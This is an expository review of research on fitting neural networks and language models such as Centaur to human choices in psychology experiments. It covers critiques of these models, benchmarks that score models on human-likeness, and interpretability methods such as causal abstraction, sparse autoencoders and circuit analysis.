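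The second experiment tested 60 people on small photographs of objects. A model that had learned both to label images and to judge how typical they were did best overall, but no model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling. Some of the label-only models did better on ordinary images, so a different model would have come out best if the experiment had used only those.

The same score applies to the made-up bandit histories, with options in place of digits. For the row with four repeated choices and constant rewards, it is 0.27, because Q-learning barely prefers any option. The highest score among the nine printed examples is 0.48, for choices of 1, 2, 3, 4 with rising rewards. On that history, where the two simple models disagree most clearly, the network's predictions are closer to Q-learning's.

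Golan and colleagues also had people respond to their constructed inputs, whereas Fintz and colleagues used the network in place of people. A bandit experiment could also test people. The experimenter could dictate the first four choices, as in the Horizon Task, and make them 1, 2, 1, 2 for 40 points each. Those choices would then give no information about what kind of person was playing. If people still tended to choose option 1 next, the network's prediction of that choice could not come entirely from telling people apart. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because dictated choices might create weaker habits than free ones.

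### Scoring language models with networks fitted to people

In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead use frozen networks fitted to human choices to measure how closely language models behave like people. They built interactive versions of 25 psychological tasks and trained a separate network on human data for each one. A language model plays a task, and the network gives the probability that a person with the same history would have made each of the model's choices. For the 23 tasks with distinct options, the main score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, so scores closer to zero are better.

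A language model can improve this score just by becoming more predictable. On average,

score = −(entropy of the language model's choices) − D(language model‖human network)

Entropy measures how unpredictable a player's choices are, and it is zero for a player that always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the human network gives "no match" a probability of 80% on every trial. A player that always answers "no match" scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, while one that gives that answer on a random 80% of trials scores −0.50, even though its behaviour is exactly what the network predicts. The divergence is 0.22 for the first player and zero for the second, so it correctly ranks the second as closer to the network.

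In the N-back task, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Always answering "no match" scored −0.249, better than real people, who scored −0.458. Measured by divergence, the same strategy scored 0.249, while the language models that kept a record of earlier trials scored between 0.042 and 0.197.

Calculating the divergence requires the probabilities behind the choices, so Cao and colleagues could do it for only two of their three language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, and on 20 tasks. Giving these models a record of earlier trials improved their main scores. For three of the four kinds of record, between 76% and 95% of the improvement came from more predictable choices. The divergence fell most when DeepSeek kept its full history, from 0.200 to 0.146, but no change in divergence was statistically significant after correction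 for multiple comparisons.

A model can also score well while its whole sequences of choices look very different from human behaviour. In a task where each round starts with a choice between three doors, GPT-5.6 Luna scored better than real people when it kept its full history. But it chose the same first door as in the previous round 95.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the human-fitted network when that network played the task by itself.

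Agreement with people on one well-known effect can be just as misleading. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 language models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In the N-back task, the models responded more to lures, which are letters that resemble a match, than to control letters, as people do. But they also reported far more false matches on control letters than people do. Measuring only the difference between lures and controls would not have revealed this.

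The human-fitted networks have the same weakness as the network in the bandit study. Cao and colleagues validated them on histories that people produced, but a language model's choices can lead to histories that people rarely or never reach. They call the scores on such histories extrapolations and say a more direct test would put people in those situations and record what they do.

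## Language models trained on many psychology experiments

Cao and colleagues needed a separate network for each of their tasks, whereas Centaur is a single network for 160 experiments. Marcel Binz and his co-authors introduced it in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on text, by training it further to predict human choices.

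The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Centaur's developers rewrote each person's whole session as a transcript in plain English, with the instructions followed by what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next on each trial. The same format works for bandits, gambles, memory tests and planning tasks. Fine-tuning trained the model to predict the keys people had pressed, but not the rest of the text.

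Centaur keeps Llama's own parameters unchanged and adds small grids of new ones, called low-rank adapters. Suppose a layer multiplies 1,000 inputs by a 1,000 × 1,000 grid of weights. A rank-8 adapter also multiplies those inputs by a 1,000 × 8 grid and then an 8 × 1,000 grid, and adds the result to the layer's output. Fine-tuning then adjusts 16,000 weights for that layer instead of a million. A higher rank allows more varied changes to the output. Centaur's adapters have rank 8 and add 0.15% to the model's parameters, or about 100 million.

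### Comparison with task-specific models

The developers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants held out from training. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.56 for established cognitive models of the individual tasks and 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning. Centaur therefore typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

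Llama came surprisingly close to the cognitive models without any training on these data. Part of the reason may be that each cognitive model had a single set of parameters for all participants, while a language model, like the recurrent networks described earlier, can adjust to a person during the session. Psychologists normally fit such models to each participant separately, so some of Centaur's lead probably comes from its developers' decision to use shared parameters.

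Centaur was also tested on three experiments that differed from those in Psych-101, its training data. The first was a two-stage planning task with magic carpets in place of the usual spaceships. The second, called Maggie's farm, was a bandit task with three options, and Psych-101 has no three-option bandits. The third used logic questions based on the Law School Admission Test, and Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning tasks.

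| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets (new story) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm (new structure) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions (new subject) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The improvement over Llama is the most informative result in this table, because both models read the same prompts. It shows that fine-tuning on some experiments helped with others. The cognitive model's result on Maggie's farm is much less informative. Guessing evenly among three options scores 1.10, so the model did only slightly better than guessing. Its parameters came from the Horizon Task, the most similar experiment in the training data. If the rewards in two tasks are on different scales, an inverse temperature that suits one task will be badly wrong for the other.

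Centaur's lead on the magic-carpet task is mostly real, because fitting the cognitive model more fairly narrows the gap only a little. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 0.59 for a cognitive model fitted to other participants in the study that the data came from.

Centaur's developers also used the entropy of each model's predicted choices to predict nearly 4 million response times, because people take longer to respond when they have more uncertainty to resolve (Hick's law). Centaur's entropies gave an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the cognitive models and 0.75 for Llama. These values include variation that the statistical model assigned to groups in the data as well as variation explained by entropy, so the differences between them are more informative than their size. Da Pelo and colleagues object that entropy is calculated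 from the choice probabilities alone. Any model that predicted choices perfectly would do well on this test, however it produced its predictions.

### The case for using Centaur to build theories

Cognitive theories are usually specialised; prospect theory, for example, describes choices between gambles but not learning or planning. Centaur's developers see a model that predicts behaviour in any domain as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and say the next step is to translate Centaur into such a theory.

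More immediately, Centaur's developers propose using it as the reference for finding a theory's mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues needed millions of decisions to train their reference network. The study of expert product ratings had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train such a network, but researchers could immediately use Centaur's predictions to improve an explicit model. The developers also suggest running planned experiments on Centaur first, to find out which design would produce the largest effect or how many participants an experiment would need.

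A language model used as a reference only has to predict a person's next choice from what that person has already done, but one used as a substitute participant has to produce a whole session by itself, including the effects the experiment was designed to measure.

### Memory and speed that no person has

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his co-authors gave Centaur simple tests of human limits. They report that it recalled up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven, and that it gave response times of one millisecond when asked to, which is faster than any human can react.

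The memory result follows from the design, because a language model can draw on any part of its prompt. A digit that appeared 200 digits ago is still available unless training has made the model lose it. The developers' comparisons would not have revealed this, because a model can predict choices in a bandit task well without having a human memory span. But the developers describe Centaur as able to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, and that includes a digit-span test.

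Bowers and his co-authors also think Centaur has not faced severe tests, so it is unclear how many of the effects that matter to psychological theory it can account for. They argue that even a model that passed such tests might not explain anything. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers believes Centaur's internal processes are too different from a person's to be informative about human cognition. The digit test doesn't establish this, because it shows only that Centaur lacks one human limit. Centaur and people might still handle other parts of a task in similar ways.

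### Predicting a person and playing alone

A model can predict a person's next choice well but behave very differently from that person when it generates its own choices. Suppose the better of two options in a bandit task changes halfway through 100 trials, and a player responds by switching once. A model that always gives a 95% probability to repeating the last choice has a negative log-likelihood of about 0.05 on each of the 98 repeats and 3.00 on the switch, for an excellent average of 0.08. But when generating its own choices, it would switch about once every 20 trials, regardless of the rewards.

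Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur in both ways on three tasks. The first was a bandit of this kind, in which one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it shifted only weakly after the swap. In some runs it kept pressing the same key to the end, and in others it chose the two options about equally often. Llama switched options more convincingly.

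The choices in this first test came from a simulated Q-learner, not people. The result shows that good prediction and good play don't always occur together, but it doesn't measure how far Centaur's behaviour is from human behaviour.

In the Horizon Task, Centaur predicted the choices of 31 people about as well as a cognitive model did. But when it played on its own, it didn't explore more when more choices remained, which is the effect the task is designed to measure. Its choices also didn't improve over the course of a game the way people's do.

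Centaur's developers had reported a different result for the same task, in which their simulated Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and gave the less familiar option a bonus similar to the one people gave it. Both reports could be accurate, because they measure different things. A player can earn a normal total and favour unfamiliar options without favouring them more in long games than in short ones. The developers also simulated the two-stage task and found a human-like mix of model-free and model-based play, so Centaur's behaviour is not uniformly bad when it plays on its own. However, its prediction score doesn't indicate which effects will appear, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as a substitute participant.

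The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Psych-101 does not include. People sort cards by colour, shape or number and must work out the current rule from feedback. When the rule changes without warning, they sometimes stick with the old one. Centaur made this mistake far more often than people did, and also abandoned correct rules more often. A four-parameter cognitive model beat it at both prediction and play, even though Namazova and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, which they say puts such models at a disadvantage.

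### Taking the task out of the prompt

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested whether Centaur needs the task description to predict people's choices. They removed information from the prompts of four experiments, in one condition leaving little besides the person's earlier choices, and Centaur kept much of its accuracy. Its success may therefore come from regularities in sequences of key presses.

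Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur with altered prompts on the four tasks where it had done best. They deleted the instructions in one version and replaced them with an instruction to always output J in another. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in both versions, and beat Llama on two. In a third version, which contained only the earlier choices, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Centaur's predictions were significantly better with the complete prompt than with any of these versions, so it did use some of the removed information.

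Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. The first version of their test is weak evidence for this, because most of the task is clear from the rest of the transcript. In one experiment, each trial describes a tree's leaves and branches, names the garden, and gives the points for planting it. A reader could work out the person's goal from twenty such trials.

The test with the misleading order has a different problem, because the transcript after the order shows a person who presses various keys and is plainly not following it. If the aim is to predict that person's next choice, ignoring the order is correct. A better test would put the order before the first trial and let Centaur make all the choices itself.

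The version with only choices is the most informative of the three, but its interpretation depends on what Centaur's score is compared with. Suppose that lower scores are better and that, on a task with two options, guessing scores 0.69, a cognitive model scores 0.65, and Centaur scores 0.45 with the full prompt and 0.60 with only the choices. With only the choices, Centaur loses more than 60% of its improvement over guessing but still beats the cognitive model. A critic who cites the loss and a defender who cites the win would both be accurate, though they would seem to contradict each other.

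### General-purpose models on the two-step task

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that even good predictions of human choices would not show human-like processing. To demonstrate this, they tried to predict choices in the two-stage task as well as Centaur does, using five ordinary language models not trained on Psych-101. Software looked up information about the task's rewards in a file and added it to each prompt.

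The best of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54, and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.58. Centaur's published score on the magic-carpet version is 0.51. The difference between Maverick and Centaur was not significant on an approximate statistical test.

There are good reasons to doubt these scores. The services that ran the models did not consistently provide the models' probabilities for each answer, so Da Pelo and colleagues asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers. They set randomness to zero, where a model should nearly always return its most probable answer. The counts therefore partly reflect irregularities in how the services run, and a model that favours an option by 60% to 40% could look almost certain. Da Pelo and colleagues treat the comparison with Centaur as descriptive. They also scored only 300 decisions per model, too few to conclude from a non-significant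 difference that two models are equally good.

A control experiment by Da Pelo and colleagues raises a larger doubt about the comparison with Centaur. When they removed the current trial's reward information from the file, Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 for a coin flip. People in this task choose before they see the reward. If the original file revealed the current trial's reward, the models had information the participants lacked, and their scores can't be compared fairly with Centaur's. Da Pelo and colleagues' general argument doesn't depend on this experiment, because two models can share a mapping and still work differently. But they haven't shown that an ordinary language model makes the same predictions as Centaur when given the same information.

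They also compare Centaur's design with the task's requirements under theories of learning. Centaur fails their requirement for learning from feedback, partly because its parameters stay frozen during the task. Frozen parameters can't be the right test, since a fitted Q-learner's parameters stay frozen too. Both models respond to new rewards through their state variables, and only an analysis of Centaur's internal states could show whether any of those states work like value estimates. Their point about memory is stronger and is consistent with the digit test. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, and Centaur has no comparable limit.

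### How small the model can be

These criticisms leave open whether Centaur's accuracy required such a large model. In an August 2026 preprint, Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen language models on Psych-101. The models came from four families and ranged from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Oh and Gobet also varied the adapters' rank and the amount of training data, because either might limit accuracy more than size does.

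They averaged scores over 38 tasks, so their figures are not comparable with the 0.44 above. On this measure, their own reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. At the same adapter rank of 8, four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters did at least as well, although they also stored their original weights more precisely. With larger adapters, smaller models were enough:

| Adapter rank | Smallest model that matched Centaur |
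|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion parameters |
| 8 | 3 billion |
| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 | 0.6 billion |

For their main comparison, Oh and Gobet fixed the rank at 16 and compared eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, which could all process equally long transcripts. On new participants in familiar experiments, the models' negative log-likelihoods ranged from 0.509 to 0.537 nats (units based on natural logarithms), a difference of 0.028. The best model typically gave the choice a participant made a probability of 60%, and the worst gave it 58%. Fine-tuning affected the scores far more than model size did, improving the average by 0.188 nats.

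They then tested the same models on eighteen new experiments from Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that is 3.5 times as large. Scores now ran from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread of 0.244, or typical probabilities of about 45% and 36%. The next table gives the improvement from using a model ten times as large:

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
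| Qwen3 after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3 after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removes almost all of larger models' advantage on the experiments it covers, but most of that advantage remains on other experiments. A small model can apparently learn how people behave in a bandit task from thousands of examples. Without examples, it has to rely on what it learned from ordinary text, and larger models learned more from that text. Centaur's developers had similarly found that smaller models were less consistent than Centaur on experiments outside the training data.

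Fine-tuning also helps much less reliably on new experiments. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. For an experiment unlike anything in Psych-101, a researcher might therefore do better with a large ordinary language model than with a small one fine-tuned on human choices.

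### Masking what participants saw

Oh and Gobet also repeated the critics' tests on more experiments and with finer distinctions, dividing each prompt into the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback and the person's earlier choices. One new kind of prompt keeps the layout of every trial but replaces the details with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape". If a model relies only on the layout and the sequence of choices, masking these details should reduce its accuracy only slightly.

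They measure the effect as retention:

R = (ln k − score with the altered prompt) / (ln k − score with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the score for guessing evenly. R is 1 if the change does no harm and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. These are the averages over 27 experiments and eight models. The last column shows what each would mean in a task with two options where the full prompt scores 0.493 and guessing scores 0.693:

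| Prompt | Retention | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 0.493 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 | 0.525 |
| Stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 | 0.717 |
| Choice history only | −0.26 | 0.745 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' accuracy only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found with Centaur. Masking the stimuli and feedback eliminated the models' advantage over guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the sequence of choices nor the layout of the trials can explain the models' accuracy. They also found that the result for choice histories in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* holds for two sequential tasks that both studies used, but not for the average experiment. The critics had tested four tasks each, and Liu and Ding had picked the ones where Centaur did best.

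A retention below zero can't come from missing information alone, because a model with no useful information could still give all k options equal probability and score exactly ln k. To score worse, it has to favor some options more strongly than the person's choices justify. Suppose a model gives an 80% probability to repeating the last choice, and the person repeats only half the time. The model scores 0.92, which is worse than the 0.69 a coin flip would score.

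Unfamiliar prompts could easily cause such mistakes. The models had not been trained on prompts that gave "some points" instead of a number, or only a list of key presses, and fine-tuning had not taught them to predict less confidently in either case. The fall therefore reflects both the loss of information the model needs and its misuse of what remains. Oh and Gobet's results show that these models, as trained, depend on stimuli and feedback, but they don't establish that choice histories contain little information. Fintz and colleagues' reward-blind network, trained only on choices, did almost as well as the one that also received rewards.

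The same approach would work here. Someone could fine-tune and test one model on masked transcripts, then compare its score with that of a model fine-tuned and tested on complete transcripts. The difference would measure what the stimuli and feedback contribute. A check that needs less computation would be to fit one number that pulls each model's predictions on masked transcripts towards even odds. If the retention then rose well above zero, much of the fall must have come from overconfidence.

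The averages also need some caution because retention becomes extreme when the full prompt barely helps. If the full prompt in the two-option example improved on guessing by only 0.02, the same masked score of 0.717 would give a retention of −1.2. A few experiments like that could pull the average below zero. The order of the conditions is more reliable, since retention fell at every step in 18 of the 27 experiments, and most of the exceptions involved conditions that were already no better than guessing. Oh and Gobet ran these tests on their own models, not on the larger Centaur, which might lose somewhat more or less.

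Their last test shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and each trial is independent of the others. Shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, people choose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, and each offer depends on the previous answer. Here shuffling did change the predictions. A good model should produce both results, but a model that ignored the earlier trials completely would also produce the first.

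### A noise ceiling and not a theory

Oh and Gobet see these models as estimates of the noise ceiling. For that purpose, a model has to predict about as well as possible from the information the participants used. If it relied on accidental features of the transcripts instead, it might predict better than a theory for reasons that have nothing to do with psychology. The masking results therefore matter to their proposal, even though they don't show how the models work.

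The similar scores on familiar experiments suggest that the ceiling is near, but they don't prove it. When Oh and Gobet trained the 14-billion-parameter model on increasing shares of Psych-101, four successive doublings of the data improved its score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. If the gains kept shrinking at that average rate, unlimited data would improve the score by about another 0.03, slightly more than the spread between the eight models. All fourteen models also learned in the same way, and Oh and Gobet accept that another training method might extract more from the same choices.

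More participants would not solve the problem with new experiments. Every subset of the data included all 160 experiments, so nobody has yet measured how much each additional kind of experiment would help. Oh and Gobet suspect that variety matters more than quantity. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 lets researchers follow a participant from one experiment to another, so a model trained on them can't show whether someone who explores a lot in a bandit task also takes risks with gambles.

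Oh and Gobet don't call their models theories, because the models don't specify how people choose. They contrast the models with ACT-R and Soar, two hand-built architectures that specify mechanisms for much of human thought and can therefore be wrong about those mechanisms. The fine-tuned models cover so many tasks partly because they don't specify mechanisms.

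## Whether the same mapping means the same mechanism

A close match between a network and a cognitive model doesn't show that they work in the same way. For instance, the earlier model that stores every reward matches Q-learning exactly. That example is artificial, but experiments with addition on a clock face show that trained networks can also find different solutions to the same task.

### Two ways to add on a clock

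In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the design used in language models, on modular addition. In modular addition, totals wrap round as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, though this study used 59 numbers instead of 12. A component of the transformer called attention controls how much the processing of one input draws on the others.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out one network's solution, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network has only the points' coordinates, so it has to multiply them together, using

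cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching formula for the sine.

The other solution, the Pizza, averages the two points. The average of the points for 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, half the angle of the right answer. The points for 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, average to a point at 195 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the average. This takes addition and absolute values, which are easier for these networks than multiplication.

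The Pizza works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 and the average of 2 and 8 are both the exact centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensated by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

The two methods also give different scores to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

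Here a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 10 + 3 and 6 + 7. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other.

This difference let Zhong and colleagues tell the networks apart. The score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in a network with constant attention, but hardly at all in one with ordinary attention. When they kept just one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

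They then trained many networks with attention strengths between these extremes. Weak attention mostly led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Of the one-layer networks that answered every held-out sum correctly, only 34% passed a strict test of whether they arranged the numbers in circles, so other methods may be common too.

The two kinds of network share a mapping if the output is defined as the answer, but not if it is defined as the probability of each answer. Measuring the output more finely can therefore reveal something about the mechanism, but this is hard to do with people, who give one response per trial and rarely face the same history twice.

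Another difficulty is deciding how much two mechanisms must differ to count as different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, for example, only 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each cluster of units responds most strongly to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining several clusters identifies one answer. The two accounts are compatible because networks can share this abstract algorithm and still differ in how they add the inputs.

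### Swapping one state between two histories

Causal abstraction tests whether a network uses the variables of a simpler model. The researcher decides which internal states of the network should correspond to those variables, then changes those states to see whether the output changes as the simpler model predicts.

In the usual test, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies one state from the second run into the first. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network trained on a two-option bandit computes Q-values. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and starting estimates of 50, Q-learning makes these predictions:

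| | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history: A pays 70, B pays 50 | 56 | 50 | 0.65 |
| Second history: A pays 20, B pays 90 | 41 | 62 | 0.11 |
| First history, with A's estimate from the second | 41 | 50 | 0.29 |

If the researcher has found the state that holds the estimate for A, the swap should lower the network's probability of choosing A from 0.65 to 0.29. If that state has no effect on the choice, the probability will stay at 0.65. If it holds all the information the network has stored, the probability will fall to 0.11. A correlation between the state and A's estimate could not distinguish these cases.

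The network may not store the estimate in a single unit. Suppose one unit holds the sum of the two estimates and another holds the difference. Their values are 106 and 6 after the first history, and 103 and −21 after the second. Copying either unit's value from the second history into the first would change both estimates. To change only one, the researcher has to convert the units' values into estimates, replace 56 with 41, and convert back, which gives 91 and −9.

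The function that makes this conversion is an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way of finding one, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. A computer adjusts the map until swaps have the effects the hypothesis predicts, then tests it on new swaps. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. Geiger and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which compute each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the units' values, as in the example.

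### Prediction errors inside a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for the variables of Q-learning in Llama 3 70B, a language model they did not fine-tune.

In tasks with several steps, Q-learning uses a temporal-difference error, which adds the value of the next situation to the reward:

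δ = r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next situation) − Q(a)

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. Suppose Q(a) is 4, and choosing option a brings no reward but leads to a place where the best option is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so the value of a rises. With γ = 0, the error is −4 and the value falls.

Llama represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 8,192 numbers in each of its 80 layers, and a single one of these numbers rarely has a clear meaning. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite those numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for features that rose and fell with the variables of a Q-learner.

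In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose left or right again for a reward. It often learned the best sequence within 30 rounds. Q-learning fitted its choices better than a version that ignored future rewards, with a total negative log-likelihood of 2,729 compared with 2,864. One feature in layer 34 correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Setting this feature to zero before each choice reduced Llama's earnings and made its choices less like a Q-learner's. Doing the same to the feature least correlated with the error did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's.

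In the second task, Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents crossing a 5 × 5 grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted better when the prompt contained the true rewards rather than random ones. Switching off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the error made its predictions clearly worse, while switching off four control features hardly affected them.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk around a network of 15 named points in three tightly connected groups, and predicted the next point. In this task, a temporal-difference learner can learn how often each point is likely to follow another over many steps. Features in Llama correlated with this learner's errors at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for the surprise of a learner that only counted single steps. Switching off the best-matching feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to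 18.9%. This drop is large given that a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time, since at least four points could come next at any step.

These results show that Llama uses features that resemble prediction errors, but not that it learns by Q-learning. A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature and the error share only about a third of their variance, and choosing the best match from many features tends to inflate the correlation. The control features were those least correlated with the error. They may have seldom been active, in which case switching them off would have had little effect anyway.

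Setting a feature to zero is also a weaker test than swapping, because zeroing could make Llama play worse even if the feature signalled only that something unexpected had happened. In a swap, the researcher would replace one history's error with another's and check how much the estimate changes. With α = 0.3, replacing an error of 20 with one of −30 should turn a rise of 6 in the estimate into a fall of 9.

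Demircan and colleagues also note that their autoencoders worked only for the task they were trained on, that they studied one family of models, and that they do not know how Llama computes the features. In the third task, later layers quickly recovered the error signal after the researchers removed it, so the feature was probably not the signal's only source.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

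A successful swap is convincing only if the alignment map is simple. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly align any algorithm that solves a task with any network that solves it. The two assumptions that matter most here are that the network's internal activity is different for every input and that some pattern of activity produces each possible answer.

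A bandit network might contain nothing like a Q-value but have different activity after every history. A flexible enough map could identify the history from the activity, calculate the Q-values itself and use them as coordinates. After the swap, the map would convert the Q-values 41 and 50 into a pattern of activity that makes the network give the predicted answer. The test would succeed even though the Q-learning happens in the map, not the network.

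They confirmed this with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesis was that the model keeps one variable for the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between the names.

With a flexible nonlinear map, the swaps worked every time in models with random weights, which could not do the task. In the largest model, the score stayed near 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. With a linear map, the score rose roughly as the model's performance did and came close to 100% only at the end.

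This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that they have no formal reason to prefer them. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the maps themselves may have supplied part of the solution. There is also good evidence that networks represent some information nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss. More complex maps may reveal this information, but researchers have no principled way to decide when a map is too complex.

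One check is to repeat the test on an untrained network. If the map also succeeds there, we learn nothing specific to the trained network from it, just as we learn little about people from a theory that fits random data. Another check is to test the map on new material. The nonlinear map failed when the training and test sentences used different names.

### Many explanations for one small network

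A simple mapping doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a computer to search almost exhaustively.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". These two always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values. If both inputs are 1, for example, "a or b" is true, while "a without b" and "b without a" are both false.

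The researchers tried both main strategies for explaining a network. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and interpreted each unit as a logical operation. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units where swaps had exactly the predicted effects. They found 159 ways of matching units to variables that passed every test, with at least one for each algorithm.

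As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. The counts also include the same algorithm located in different units, a difference that would matter little to a psychologist. However, Méloux and colleagues also found over 3,000 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem extends beyond logic puzzles.

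They also ask whether explanations need to be unique. If all the explanations of a network predict its behaviour and show how to change it, an engineer can use any of them. This disagreement had come up earlier, after Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that a swap can work through a pathway the network normally leaves dormant, and so give a false picture of its mechanism. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that this definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the critics had trained and tested their maps. But a psychologist who wants to know whether a network computes values needs more than a useful description, because the question stays open if a model with values and a model without them both pass every test.

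### Simplified copies on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's internal states before interpreting them. Eckstein and colleagues, for example, summarised the 32 numbers in their memory module with a few principal components. The simplified version can describe the network well on familiar inputs but badly on unfamiliar ones.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on transformers that had learned to close brackets correctly. In "([])", the square bracket has to close before the round one. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The trained networks roughly followed an understandable method, in which one layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested and the next finds the latest open bracket at the right depth.

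The researchers built working copies of these networks with a simplified second layer. One kind kept only a few dimensions of the vectors that attention uses to find the right bracket. With four dimensions, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the copy often disagreed with it.

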